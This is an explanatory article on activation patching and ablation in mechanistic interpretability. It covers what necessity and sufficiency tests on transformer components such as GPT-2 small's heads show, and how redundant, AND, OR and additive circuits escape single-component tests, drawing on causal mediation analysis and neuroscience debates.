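# Necessity and sufficiency tests in mechanistic interpretability, and effects that no single component carries

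## Interventions on the parts of a language model

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. They typically identify a few internal parts and assign each a role in some behaviour. For example, one group of parts detects that a name in the sentence is a repeat, and another copies the remaining name to the output. To test such an explanation, researchers can remove a part and check whether the behaviour disappears, which would make the part necessary, or restore or keep only that part and check whether the behaviour comes back, which would make it sufficient.

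These tests are easiest to interpret when a behaviour depends on a few parts with separate functions, which is often not the case in language models. Researchers can remove any single part and find that the model behaves much as before, and it is then unclear what this shows about the causes of its behaviour.

### Heads, MLP blocks and the residual stream

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 on which much of the work in this field relies, the list has 768 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small, and each layer contains two kinds of component:

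- **Attention heads** move information between positions in the text. At the last word of a sentence, for instance, a head can fetch information from the position of a name near the beginning. GPT-2 small has twelve heads in each layer, 144 in all.
- **MLP blocks** (multi-layer perceptrons) work on each position separately and apply a nonlinear transformation to the vector there. The individual units inside them are neurons.

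No component replaces the vector it receives. Each one computes an output and adds it to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

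where $h_0$ is the vector for the original token, $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ are the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP block in layer $k$. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next.

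The attention term is itself a sum of the outputs of the heads in a layer. Textbooks describe the heads' results as being joined and then multiplied by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues pointed out that splitting the matrix into one block per head and adding the heads' separate outputs gives the same answer. A researcher can therefore remove or replace a single head without altering the other heads in the layer.

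The sum also determines how the components connect. The input to a head in layer 9 still includes the output of a head in layer 2, as one term among many, so one can draw the model as a graph with a node for each component and an edge from each component to every later one. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) counted about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small at roughly this level of detail. The graph can also be finer, with a node for each neuron or each token position, or coarser. A circuit is a subset of the nodes and edges proposed as responsible for a behaviour.

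The graph simplifies the network in two ways. First, layer normalisation rescales the whole vector before it enters a component, so a large change in one term slightly alters the weight of all the others. Second, the effects of components' outputs on behaviour may not add up, even though the outputs themselves do in the residual stream, because later components compute nonlinear functions of the total.

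### One patching experiment, step by step

The most studied behaviour in this literature is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task and tested the model on 100,000 such sentences. The model scored the right name above the repeated name in 99.3% of them. Researchers still use the task partly because the answer is a single token, which makes scoring easy, and because they can vary the names, places and sentence templates in a controlled way (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, 2026).

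Researchers use activation patching to find where in the model the choice between the names takes place. An activation is the value a component produces during a particular run, and patching copies that value into a different run. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the widely used software library TransformerLens, works through the procedure on a sentence similar to the one above.

1. **Clean run.** The researcher gives the model "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" and stores all its activations. The logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" comes to +3.34.
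2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher changes one word, so that the sentence ends "Mary gave the bag to". The right answer is now "John", and the same subtraction gives −3.20.
3. **Patched run.** The researcher gives the model the corrupted sentence again, but overwrites one chosen activation with its stored value from the clean run. The model computes everything downstream from the altered value.
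4. **Measurement.** The researcher takes the logit difference once more and sees how far it has moved from −3.20 towards +3.34.

Researchers usually put the result on a common scale:

$$\text{score} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. For this pair of sentences, the clean and corrupted logit differences are 6.54 apart, so a patch that brought the logit difference up to 0.07 would score 0.5. Scores can also fall below 0, when a patch pushes the model further towards the wrong name, or rise above 1, when it pushes the model past its clean performance.

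The tutorial repeats the patch for every layer and position, over eight sentences whose clean and corrupted averages are +3.55 and −3.55. Each patch replaces the residual stream at one position, which is the sum of everything that earlier components have added there. In the early layers, only the position of the word that differs between the two sentences matters. Around layers 7 and 8 (of layers numbered 0 to 11), the effect moves to the final word, "to", and from then on a patch there restores the clean answer almost completely. These two positions are expected, since the sentences differ in only one word and the model computes its prediction from the last position. The sharp shift between them, with no stop at any intermediate word, is more informative. A researcher would next patch the individual heads in those layers to see which ones cause the shift.

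Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, warns against overinterpreting this kind of plot, which shows where the information about the second subject is but little about what the model computes from it. The plot would look the same whether the heads in layers 7 and 8 carry forward the fact that "John" is a repeat, or carry the name itself and later components make the comparison.

The logit difference is the usual measure because it isolates the choice between the two names. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small almost always gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, but the right name's average probability was only 49%. The rest of the probability goes to the wrong name and to continuations such as "the" or "them", which are unrelated to working out who received the drink. A logit difference of 3.5 means that the right name is about 33 times as probable as the wrong one,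 whatever their combined probability.

Choosing the corrupted sentence takes as much care as choosing the measure, because patching can only detect components whose activations differ between the two runs. Some part of GPT-2 small presumably represents that a person's name should come next, but that is true of both sentences, so patching that part changes nothing and scores 0. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several corruptions of the same sentence that expose different things. Replacing both names with new ones while keeping the grammar shows where the model represents the names. Replacing the repeated "John" with a third name shows which components depend on the repetition. An older alternative adds random noise to the vectors of the key words. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*,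 advise against it because noise can push the model into internal states that ordinary text does not produce.

The copying can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Researchers call this noising, and the procedure described above denoising. Noising tests necessity, and denoising tests sufficiency.

### Ablating nodes and edges

Ablation means replacing a component's activation with a value meant to carry no relevant information. Its variants differ in which value they use.

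Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. It is simple, but zero has no special meaning inside a network. Suppose a head adds roughly the same vector on every input, and later components depend on that constant. Setting the head's output to zero then removes the constant along with whatever the head contributes to the task, so the damage may be a poor measure of that contribution.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over some set of texts, which keeps what is constant across those texts and erases what varies. The choice of texts therefore determines what is erased. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because their test sentences all contain a repeated name and an average over those would have kept the information that a name was repeated. They averaged separately for each template so that the grammar at each position stayed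 the same.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another input. If that input is the corrupted sentence, resample ablation and noising are the same operation. Advocates of resample ablation argue that zeros and averages take the model too far from activations it could really produce. Conmy and colleagues prefer resample ablation, though they also ran their experiments with zeros for comparison.

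All of these interventions can target a node or an edge. A node intervention changes a component's output for everything downstream, while an edge intervention changes it for only one recipient. Edge interventions are possible because the residual stream is additive. The input to head B is a sum that includes head A's output, so a researcher can replace that term in B's input and leave it unchanged everywhere else. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, extends the idea to chosen routes through the graph. They first used it to find heads whose effect on the logits doesn't pass through any other head.

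Heimersheim and Nanda describe a case where patching an edge distinguishes two possibilities that patching a node does not. Component A might influence the output only through B, or it might influence the output directly while B receives A's signal and strengthens or dampens it. Patching A as a node gives the same result in both cases. Patching the edge from A to the output separates them, because that edge has an effect only in the second case.

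### From drug trials to circuits

Before interventions became common, researchers relied heavily on probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the property. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, objected that the information may be there by coincidence, without the model using it, and that it is hard to separate what the network represents from what the probe itself has learned. Maps of which words a head attends to have a similar weakness. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount experiments from 2019 in which researchers drastically altered attention patterns without changing the model's predictions.

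An intervention avoids both problems. The researcher keeps the input and all the weights fixed and changes one activation, so any change in the output is caused by that change. A correlation cannot establish this causal link. Researchers can still disagree about what the effect means, particularly if the model would never produce the substituted value by itself.

The reasoning comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics concerned with how a cause produces its effect through intermediate steps. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the example of a drug that gives patients a headache. They take aspirin for it, and the aspirin has an effect of its own on the disease. To measure what the drug does directly, an experimenter can hold everyone's aspirin intake fixed. No such control isolates what the drug does *through* the aspirin, because holding aspirin fixed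 does not switch the drug off. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient the amount of aspirin he or she would have taken under treatment. Any change in recovery then comes by way of the aspirin:

$$\text{indirect effect} = E\left[Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}\right] - E\left[Y_{x^*}\right]$$

Here $Y$ is recovery, $x^*$ means no drug, and $Z_x$ is the aspirin intake that the drug would have caused. Clinicians can rarely measure this effect, because they would need to observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Researchers can measure it in a neural network by running the model twice.

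In Vig and colleagues' study of gender bias in GPT-2 models, neurons and attention heads play the role of the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", the model in their example gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" instead of "nurse", the ratio rises to 13.1. To find how much of that change flows through a particular neuron, they left "nurse" in the sentence and set the neuron to the value it takes on "man". This is the same intervention as the patched run in the experiment above, though they did not call it that. On one set of pronoun sentences, they found that intervening on 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had as much effect as intervening on all of them. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) trace the first interventions on activations to 2017 and 2018, but credit Vig and colleagues' work with making the approach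 popular.

Researchers then moved from ranking components to assembling circuits. In 2022 Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that GPT-2 small uses for the indirect-object task. They worked backwards from the logits, looking at each step for earlier heads that fed the ones they had already found. A year later Conmy and colleagues automated the search. Their algorithm starts at the output, replaces the signal on each incoming edge with its corrupted value, and permanently deletes the edge if the model's predictions shift by less than a set threshold. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, it kept 68 of the 32,000 edges. Patching was also slow, because every patch needs its own run of the model. Nanda proposed using gradients to estimate all the patches at once. He calculated that this would be about 30,000 times faster for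 patching every head at every position in GPT-2 XL on a text of 100 tokens. He recommended using the estimates to generate hypotheses, then checking those with more rigorous methods.

### When no single removal matters

A language model may need a group of parts even when removing any one of them changes little. This strains an inference that much of this practice relies on, that a part matters little if removing it changes little. In the indirect-object study, Wang and colleagues knocked out the MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time, and the model still did the task well except when they removed the first block. When they knocked out the other eleven together, the model could not do the task at all.

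Kadem and Zheng describe the simplest way a behaviour can survive the removal of any single component. Two components do the same job, so removing either has a small effect and removing both has a large one. But the same pattern could arise if one component changed its output only after another was removed, or if every component contributed a little and the model could do without any one contribution. Removing components one at a time does not distinguish these mechanisms. It is therefore unclear whether "no single component is necessary" is a finding about what causes a behaviour or only a report that no single removal had a large effect, and what further experiments would make it a finding about causes.

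## What it means for a component to be necessary or sufficient

"Necessary" and "sufficient" have different meanings in logic and in the study of causes. Researchers who patch neural networks test whether components are necessary or sufficient in the causal sense. The result depends on the replacement value, the prompts and how large an effect must be to count.

### Logical conditions and the but-for test

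In logic, "necessary" and "sufficient" describe how P and Q are related when the statement "if P, then Q" is true. P is sufficient for Q because Q is true whenever P is. Q is necessary for P because P is never true without Q. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay gives the example of a bachelor in *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study...*, published in The Transmitter. Being unmarried is necessary for being a bachelor but not sufficient, since a bachelor must also be an adult man. Being a bachelor is sufficient for being unmarried.

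Logical necessity and sufficiency describe which facts occur together, not whether one causes another. Suppose that, in a set of test prompts, an attention head in a language model is active on exactly those the model answers correctly. Over that set, the head's activity is logically both necessary and sufficient for a correct answer. Its output might still have no influence on the answer, for instance if an earlier component causes both the head's activity and the correct answer. Logical conditions also allow no exceptions, so a single correct answer with the head inactive would refute the claim of necessity.

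A causal claim about a component is a claim about what would happen if the component were different. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces this idea to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that, for a cause and its effect, "if the first object had not been, the second had never existed". Lawyers use the same idea in the but-for test, under which a defendant's act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The philosopher David Lewis defined the idea formally in 1973. In his definition, an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred.

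If C and E both occurred, Lewis's account makes it automatically true that E would have occurred if C had. Only the second condition, that E would not have occurred without C, needs checking, so the but-for test is a test of necessity. Testing whether C is enough to produce E means taking a case where both were absent and asking whether adding C would have produced E. Lewis also accepted that an event can be a cause without passing the but-for test, and philosophers have since developed theories of causation for such cases.

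### Three probabilities and a worked example

Pearl turned the two questions into probabilities. In *Probabilities of causation* he starts from the courts, where a plaintiff should win if the defendant's action was more probably than not the cause of the damage. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, add that epidemiologists ask the same question when they estimate how likely it is that an exposure was responsible for a case of disease. Let $X$ be a factor that is present (1) or absent (0), and $Y$ an outcome that occurs (1) or does not (0). Write $Y_{x}$ for the outcome if the factor were present and $Y_{x'}$ for the outcome if it were absent. Then:

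$$PN = P(Y_{x'}=0 \mid X=1,\,Y=1)$$

$$PS = P(Y_{x}=1 \mid X=0,\,Y=0)$$

$$PNS = P(Y_{x}=1,\;Y_{x'}=0)$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that, in a case where the factor and the outcome both occurred, the outcome would not have occurred without the factor. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that, in a case where neither occurred, adding the factor would have produced the outcome. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the chance, across all cases, that the outcome would occur with the factor and would not occur without it.

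In an invented example, a head is either active or inactive. A researcher runs a model on 100 prompts, then reruns each one with the head switched to its other state.

| Head in the normal run | Answer in the normal run | Prompts | Answers that change when the head is switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Right | 50 | 20 |
| Active | Wrong | 10 | 2 |
| Inactive | Right | 10 | 4 |
| Inactive | Wrong | 30 | 24 |

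The first row gives PN. Of the 50 prompts with an active head and a right answer, 20 go wrong when the researcher switches the head off, so PN is 20/50, or 0.40. The last row gives PS, which is 24/30, or 0.80. For PNS, the researcher counts the prompts where the model is right with the head active and wrong with it inactive. These are the same 20 and 24 prompts, so PNS is 44/100, or 0.44. The middle rows contribute nothing, because those prompts have already failed one half of the definition in the normal run. Tian and Pearl give the general relation:

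$$PNS = P(X{=}1,Y{=}1)\,PN + P(X{=}0,Y{=}0)\,PS$$

Here that is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.44.

This head is sufficient more often than it is necessary. In 30 of the 50 prompts in the first row, the model answers correctly without it, so the rest of the network is enough for those prompts. In 6 of the 30 prompts in the last row, activating the head doesn't help, so something else must be missing or counteracting its effect.

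Among clean runs that show the behaviour, the share in which noising a component destroys it estimates the probability of necessity (PN). Among corrupted runs that lack the behaviour, the share in which denoising the component restores it estimates the probability of sufficiency (PS). A head always outputs something, so it counts as "absent" when its output is the value it takes on the corrupted prompt.

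### Two tests that both go by the name of sufficiency

Researchers also call a set of components sufficient when the model still performs the behaviour with everything else ablated. This test differs from denoising, and a component can pass either one and fail the other.

Denoising leaves the rest of the network running on the corrupted prompt, which still supplies the information that the two prompts share. In the indirect-object task, this includes the fact that a person's name should come next. A restored component only has to supply what differs, which is the choice of name. If the researcher instead ablates everything else, the component has to produce the behaviour without the shared information.

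The tests also differ in whether downstream components can respond. Parker (2022), in *Neurobiological reduction*, describes a small circuit of nerve cells in which a neuron $x_1$ excites three others, $x_2$ to $x_4$, and an output neuron $y$ fires only if it receives the summed input of all four. Activating $x_1$ makes $y$ fire, so $x_1$ appears to be sufficient, but activating it would not make $y$ fire if an experimenter silenced the other three. Similarly, an early attention head that works by passing information to later heads can restore the answer in a corrupted run, where the later heads respond to it, but not once a researcher has ablated them.

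The opposite can happen when the corrupted prompt supports the wrong answer. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference, and the other components together add 2 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted prompt and 0 when they are replaced with their averages. Restoring the head in the corrupted run gives 2 − 3 = −1, so the wrong name still has the higher logit. Running the head with everything else ablated gives 2 + 0 = 2, so the right name has the higher logit. The head is sufficient by the second test but not the first, although it adds 2 in both.

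### Background, inputs and thresholds

Whether a component is necessary or sufficient depends on what else is happening at the time. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* (Denny, Lebois and Ramirez, 2017) reviews rodent experiments that illustrate this in the dentate gyrus, a brain region involved in memory. Inactivating the region often impaired the formation of memories but not their retrieval, which suggests that retrieval does not need the region. But inhibiting only the 6–9% of its cells that had been active during learning did impair retrieval. Inhibiting a similar share of randomly chosen active cells did not.

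Activation experiments gave a similar contrast. Switching on most of the region impaired memory, but switching on the 4–6% of cells active when a memory formed was enough to make the animal behave as if it remembered. Denny and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask under what conditions the region is necessary, rather than whether it is. They note that the answer depends on the number of cells, their history, and the timing and length of the intervention.

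In a language model, the background includes the replacement value and the state of every other component. The set of prompts also matters. Mueller imagines a component that detects geography terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a third that predicts the names of countries. The first two may have nearly the same effect on a narrow set of texts. If every text contains both kinds of term, the model may need only one of the two detectors. On texts with only geography terms, the geography detector could be necessary. Each result is correct only for its own set of texts.

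Researchers also have to decide how large a change must be to count. Suppose noising a head reduces the logit difference between the right and wrong names from 3.5 to 1.0. That is a loss of over two-thirds, so a researcher who requires a loss of half would call the head necessary. But the right name is still about 2.7 times as probable as the wrong one, so a researcher who counts only changes of answer would say the head is not necessary. Mueller points out that circuit studies often measure continuous effects and then use an arbitrary threshold to decide whether each component is in the circuit.

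Averaging also hides differences between prompts. A patch that reduces the logit difference by 1 on average may reduce it by 1 on every prompt, or by 4 on a quarter of the prompts and not at all on the rest. If the clean logit difference is 3.5 on every prompt, the model keeps all its answers in the first case. In the second case it changes its answer on a quarter of the prompts, and on those the component is necessary by any ordinary standard. Effects in opposite directions can also cancel. In the invented example above, the model gets 80 of the 100 prompts right with the head active on every prompt and 42 with it inactive on every prompt. The difference of 38 is the 44 prompts on which the head helps minus the 6 on which it does harm.

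A full claim of necessity would therefore specify the component, the behaviour, the prompts, the replacement value, the threshold, and whether the claim holds for every prompt or on average. "Head 9.9 is necessary for the task" specifies only the component and the behaviour.

### Can patching show that a component was necessary?

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often draw stronger conclusions from patching than it can support. The paper uses Pearl's causal ladder, which sorts questions into associations, interventions and counterfactuals, and illustrates it with a model that refuses harmful requests. A probe that predicts refusals from activations establishes an association. Overwriting the activations and measuring the change in the refusal rate establishes the effect of an intervention.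 A counterfactual question is about a single case, such as what change in the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it complied with. Evidence for one rung of the ladder does not by itself support a claim on the next.

On this view, a typical patching experiment on a set of components $S$ shows that the average output over prompts changes when the researcher sets their activations $h_S$ to some other value $\tilde h_S$:

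$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[p(y \mid do(h_S := \tilde h_S),\, x)\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[p(y \mid x)\big]$$

Joshi and colleagues say that this makes $S$ a sufficient "control handle", a place where an intervention can shift the behaviour. To call $S$ necessary is to make a counterfactual claim about a particular prompt $x_0$, that ablating $S$ would have changed the output:

$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)$$

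They hold that this requires a structural model, a set of equations describing how each variable depends on the others, together with a statement of what stays fixed. To call $S$ *the* mechanism, a researcher must also rule out other pathways that could have the same effect. They are partly concerned with wording. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that about half could be read as going beyond the evidence.

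The first formula does not separate sufficiency from necessity, though the warning about wording is fair. It holds whenever the average output changes, whether a denoising patch restores a behaviour or a noising patch destroys one. The two formulas differ in that the first is about an average and the second is about one prompt. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing in both directions, which Heimersheim and Nanda had already proposed, as a practical step towards closing the gap.

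In a neural network, it is easy to get from the average to the single prompt because the network is already a structural model, with every equation supplied by its code and weights. Mueller, an author of the 2026 paper, wrote two years earlier that counterfactuals are "easy to obtain" in neural networks because researchers control the whole computation. A doctor who asks whether a patient would have recovered without a drug has to make assumptions about unrecorded facts, whereas the prompt and the weights determine a network's logits. To evaluate the second formula, the researcher can run $x_0$ again with $S$ set to zero and compare the outputs.

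In the invented example, suppose the researcher knew only the counts from the normal run and the two totals, 80 right answers with the head active throughout and 42 with it inactive. Tian and Pearl's bounds would then place PNS between 0.38 and 0.58. Medical researchers usually cannot narrow the range further, but running each prompt twice gives the exact figure, 0.44.

Once a researcher has specified the component, the replacement value and the prompt, running the model is enough to determine whether the component was necessary on that occasion. But this may not be the counterfactual the researcher had in mind. Later components could respond to the ablation, or the researcher could hold them at their original values. These two experiments can give different answers, and "necessary" could refer to either. The replacement value raises a similar problem. Mueller repeats an example of Nanda's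 in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their average is at the centre, a state the network never produces. Mean ablation then shows what the network does in that impossible state, which may differ from what it would do if the neurons merely carried no information about the task.

The case for requiring a structural model is stronger when the claim is about a concept. Take the claim "The model would have complied if it had not recognised the request as harmful." The code contains no variable for recognising harm, so the researcher must first show which activations correspond to it, and that changing them changes nothing else of importance. The case is also stronger for claims about untested prompts, because rerunning one prompt does not show what the model would do on another. According to Joshi and colleagues, it is still an open question when patching a transformer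 amounts to a true counterfactual.

### The same dispute in neuroscience

Geneticists had used the terms "necessary" and "sufficient" for about 70 years, according to Anderson and Sternberg's *A myopic view of “necessity and sufficiency”* (2019), well before interpretability researchers applied them to language models. They call a gene necessary for a process if the process fails when the gene loses its function. They call it sufficient if extra activity of the gene produces the process in excess, or at a time or place where it does not normally occur.

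*The command neuron concept* (Kupfermann and Weiss, 1978) applied the two criteria to single nerve cells. Researchers at the time used "command neuron" loosely for any cell that evoked a behaviour when stimulated. Kupfermann and Weiss had been studying a giant neuron in the sea slug *Aplysia* that seemed an ideal candidate. In a 1990 retrospective, they recalled that stimulating it never evoked any behaviour and it could only modify activity already under way. Yet some of their colleagues were calling the equivalent cells in related species command neurons.

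"The Command Neuron Concept" (Kupfermann and Weiss, 1978) proposed keeping the term "command neuron" for neurons that are both necessary and sufficient to start a behaviour, and described how to test this. The experimenter records how the neuron fires during the behaviour, removes it to see whether the stimulus still produces the response, and then fires it in its normal pattern to see whether the complete behaviour follows. Using the normal pattern resembles the later preference for resample ablation, since both are meant to keep the intervention within the range of what the system does by itself.

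Optogenetics, which lets experimenters switch chosen neurons on and off with light, has since made both tests common. Lindsay cites recent papers that call a part of the brainstem necessary and sufficient for the structure of mouse cries, and a group of neurons in the thalamus necessary and sufficient for mice to remember one another.

*The phrase “necessary and sufficient”* (2018), a notice from EASE, an association of science editors, reports that Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara objected to the phrase in 2018 and recommended "indispensable and inducing" instead in most cases. Their argument starts from the phrase's logical meaning. Having four equal sides and four equal angles is necessary and sufficient for a polygon to be a square, which means that every square has these properties and every polygon that has them is a square. Genes do not work this way. A gene may be sufficient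 to produce a process without being necessary, because another gene could also have produced it.

Anderson and Sternberg reply that geneticists use "necessary and sufficient" as shorthand for the results of two experiments, not as a definition, and that any other pair of words would also be shorthand. They add that no biologist who calls a gene sufficient means that it would work in a test tube of water.

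This defence works less well for interpretability, where researchers do run something close to the test-tube experiment when they ablate everything outside a circuit. They call the circuit sufficient if it still produces the behaviour, but they also call a component sufficient if it restores a behaviour in an otherwise intact network. The Yoshiharas' term, "inducing", fits only the second case, so using it would at least distinguish the two.

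They also complained that necessity can be trivial. An animal that loses the neurons controlling its legs may become less aggressive, even if those neurons have no direct role in aggression. Anderson and Sternberg accept that this can happen and compare it to a car. Removing either the petrol or the accelerator stops the car, but pressing the accelerator makes it go faster, while adding petrol to a half-full tank does not. An experimenter therefore has to increase each one to tell them apart. Similarly, a noising result alone can't show whether an attention head has a direct role in a behaviour or is only needed for the behaviour to occur.

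Gomez-Marin argues in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior* that replacing the words "necessary" and "sufficient" would not be enough. In his account, neuroscientists silence a circuit and see a behaviour fail, say that the circuit is necessary, and mean that it explains the behaviour. In his view, the explanation does not follow from the necessity, because the experiment only reproduces an effect under conditions that the experimenter arranged. Similarly, in patching, a head can pass the tests for both necessity and sufficiency while researchers still do not know what it computes.

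Lindsay objects that complex behaviour always depends on many conditions that are sufficient only together. Mouse cries need lungs and vocal cords as well as a brainstem. They also depend on the chemical state of circuits downstream of the stimulated neurons, which the experimenter usually cannot observe. A second laboratory with a slightly different set-up may therefore reach the opposite conclusion about the same neurons. "Sufficiency is always a conditional claim", she writes, and she argues that researchers should focus on understanding the conditions. Interpretability researchers can do this more easily because they can record the state of every component during a run and reproduce it exactly.

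The neuroscientists' debate also exposed a difficulty with groups. If activating a population of neurons starts a behaviour and silencing them stops it, different cells within the population may be responsible for the two results. Anderson and Sternberg mention a single pair of neurons that controls feeding in fruit flies. They suggest that activating one of the two might be enough to start feeding, while stopping it might require silencing both. The pair would then be necessary and sufficient as a population, although neither neuron would be necessary by itself. Kupfermann and Weiss had proposed the term "command system" in 1978 for a group that meets both criteria when its individual members do not.

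## What each test detects when components combine by AND, by OR or by addition

The result of noising or denoising a single component depends on how later components combine its activation with others. If two heads contribute equally to a behaviour, both may seem necessary, or neither, depending on how the next component uses their outputs. In small invented circuits, one can work out exactly which components each test finds.

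### Two inputs

Heimersheim and Nanda consider three components, A, B and C, inside a larger network. A and B feed C, and only C feeds the output. In the clean run A and B both carry the relevant signal, and in the corrupted run neither does.

Suppose C needs both signals, so that C = A AND B. Noising either A or B in the clean run deprives C of one signal, and the behaviour disappears, so noising detects both inputs. Denoising only A or only B in the corrupted run still leaves C without the other signal, so the behaviour does not return. Denoising therefore detects neither input, although denoising C itself restores the behaviour.

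Now suppose either signal is enough, so that C = A OR B. Noising A or B alone has no effect because the other still supplies a signal. Denoising either one restores the behaviour, so only denoising detects both inputs.

Each result is correct for the state the other input was in, but A may still play a part in the behaviour even if patching it has no effect.

Heimersheim and Nanda also describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Noising finds the head, the neuron and the vectors for both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its restored value already reflects everything upstream. A researcher could thus restore the whole behaviour by patching the neuron alone and learn nothing about the head. In their summary, successful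 denoising identifies a cross-section of the circuit, while successful noising identifies members of it.

### Any two of three inputs

Running both tests on each component would find A and B in either circuit, but would miss every input if C had a third input, D, and needed any two of the three signals. Noising A alone leaves B and D, which are enough for C. Denoising A alone restores only one of the two signals C needs. The same is true of B and D. The inputs' effect appears only when two are changed together, since noising any two destroys the behaviour and denoising any two restores it.

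| How C combines its inputs | Noise one | Noise two | Denoise one | Denoise two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | Behaviour fails | Fails | Stays absent | Returns |
| A OR B | Continues | Fails | Returns | Returns |
| Any two of A, B and D | Continues | Fails | Stays absent | Returns |
| A + B, in equal parts | Half remains | Fails | Half returns | Returns |

Every row except the last follows one rule. If C needs at least $k$ of $n$ signals, a researcher must noise $n-k+1$ inputs to destroy the behaviour and denoise $k$ to restore it. AND is the case $k=n$, and OR is the case $k=1$. For any $k$ in between, noising or denoising a single input has no effect. Testing pairs reveals the two-of-three circuit but would miss a component that needs three of five signals. There are also many more pairs than single heads to test, with 10,296 pairs in GPT-2 small.

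An MLP block could implement the two-of-three rule with two neurons. Let $x$ be the number of signals that arrive, and let ReLU be the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Then

$$C = \text{ReLU}(x-1) - \text{ReLU}(x-2)$$

gives 0 when $x$ is 0 or 1, and 1 when $x$ is 2 or 3. Removing one of the three signals leaves C's output at exactly 1, so no measurement of the final logits, however fine, would register the removal. A measurement at C's input would, because $x$ falls from 3 to 2. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this kind of internal measurement in some cases, for instance the attention that one head pays to a name. But a researcher has to suspect C already to know where to measure.

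### Twenty heads and a threshold

A behaviour can also survive the removal of any one component because many components each add a little. Suppose that without a group of 20 heads, the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's is −5. Each head adds 0.5 to this difference, so with all 20 it is +5. If the model is choosing between only these two answers, removing heads has the following effects.

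| Heads removed | Logit difference | Probability of right answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.0 | 99.3% | Right |
| 1 | +4.5 | 98.9% | Right |
| 5 | +2.5 | 92.4% | Right |
| 10 | 0 | 50.0% | Tie |
| 11 | −0.5 | 37.8% | Wrong |
| 20 | −5.0 | 0.7% | Wrong |

Removing any one of the 20 heads lowers the logit difference by 10% but leaves accuracy unchanged. In denoising, restoring one head raises the difference from −5 to −4.5, and the model still answers wrongly. Both tests therefore detect every head when the metric is logit difference, but neither detects any single head when the metric is accuracy, as in the two-of-three circuit.

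Accuracy can also exaggerate a head's importance. Once ten heads are gone, removing any one of the others changes the answer, so a researcher who started from that state might call that head decisive, even though it adds the same 0.5 as the rest. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about both errors and recommend continuous measures for exploration. They accept accuracy for checking whether the model still gets the answer right with a finished circuit.

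Probability is continuous but has a milder form of the same problem. The first removal lowers it by 0.4 percentage points and the eleventh by 12.2. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference can improve even when a patch restores nothing. In the eight-sentence patching experiment described earlier, a patch that destroyed the model's ability to tell the names apart would bring the difference from −3.55 to about 0 and score 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest checking the two logits separately.

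Even with a continuous measure, a cut-off can cause a search to miss the heads. Suppose an automated search tests heads one at a time and permanently deletes any head whose removal lowers the logit difference by less than 0.6. Each removal lowers it by 0.5, so the search deletes all 20 heads, and the logit difference ends at −5.

Although the heads' effects only add, the starting point also determines whether the heads appear to form an AND or an OR circuit when measured by accuracy. If the logit difference without them were −9.75, all 20 together would bring it to +0.25, and removing any one would change the answer, so they would look like an AND circuit. If it were −0.25, any one head would be enough to make it positive, so they would look like an OR circuit.

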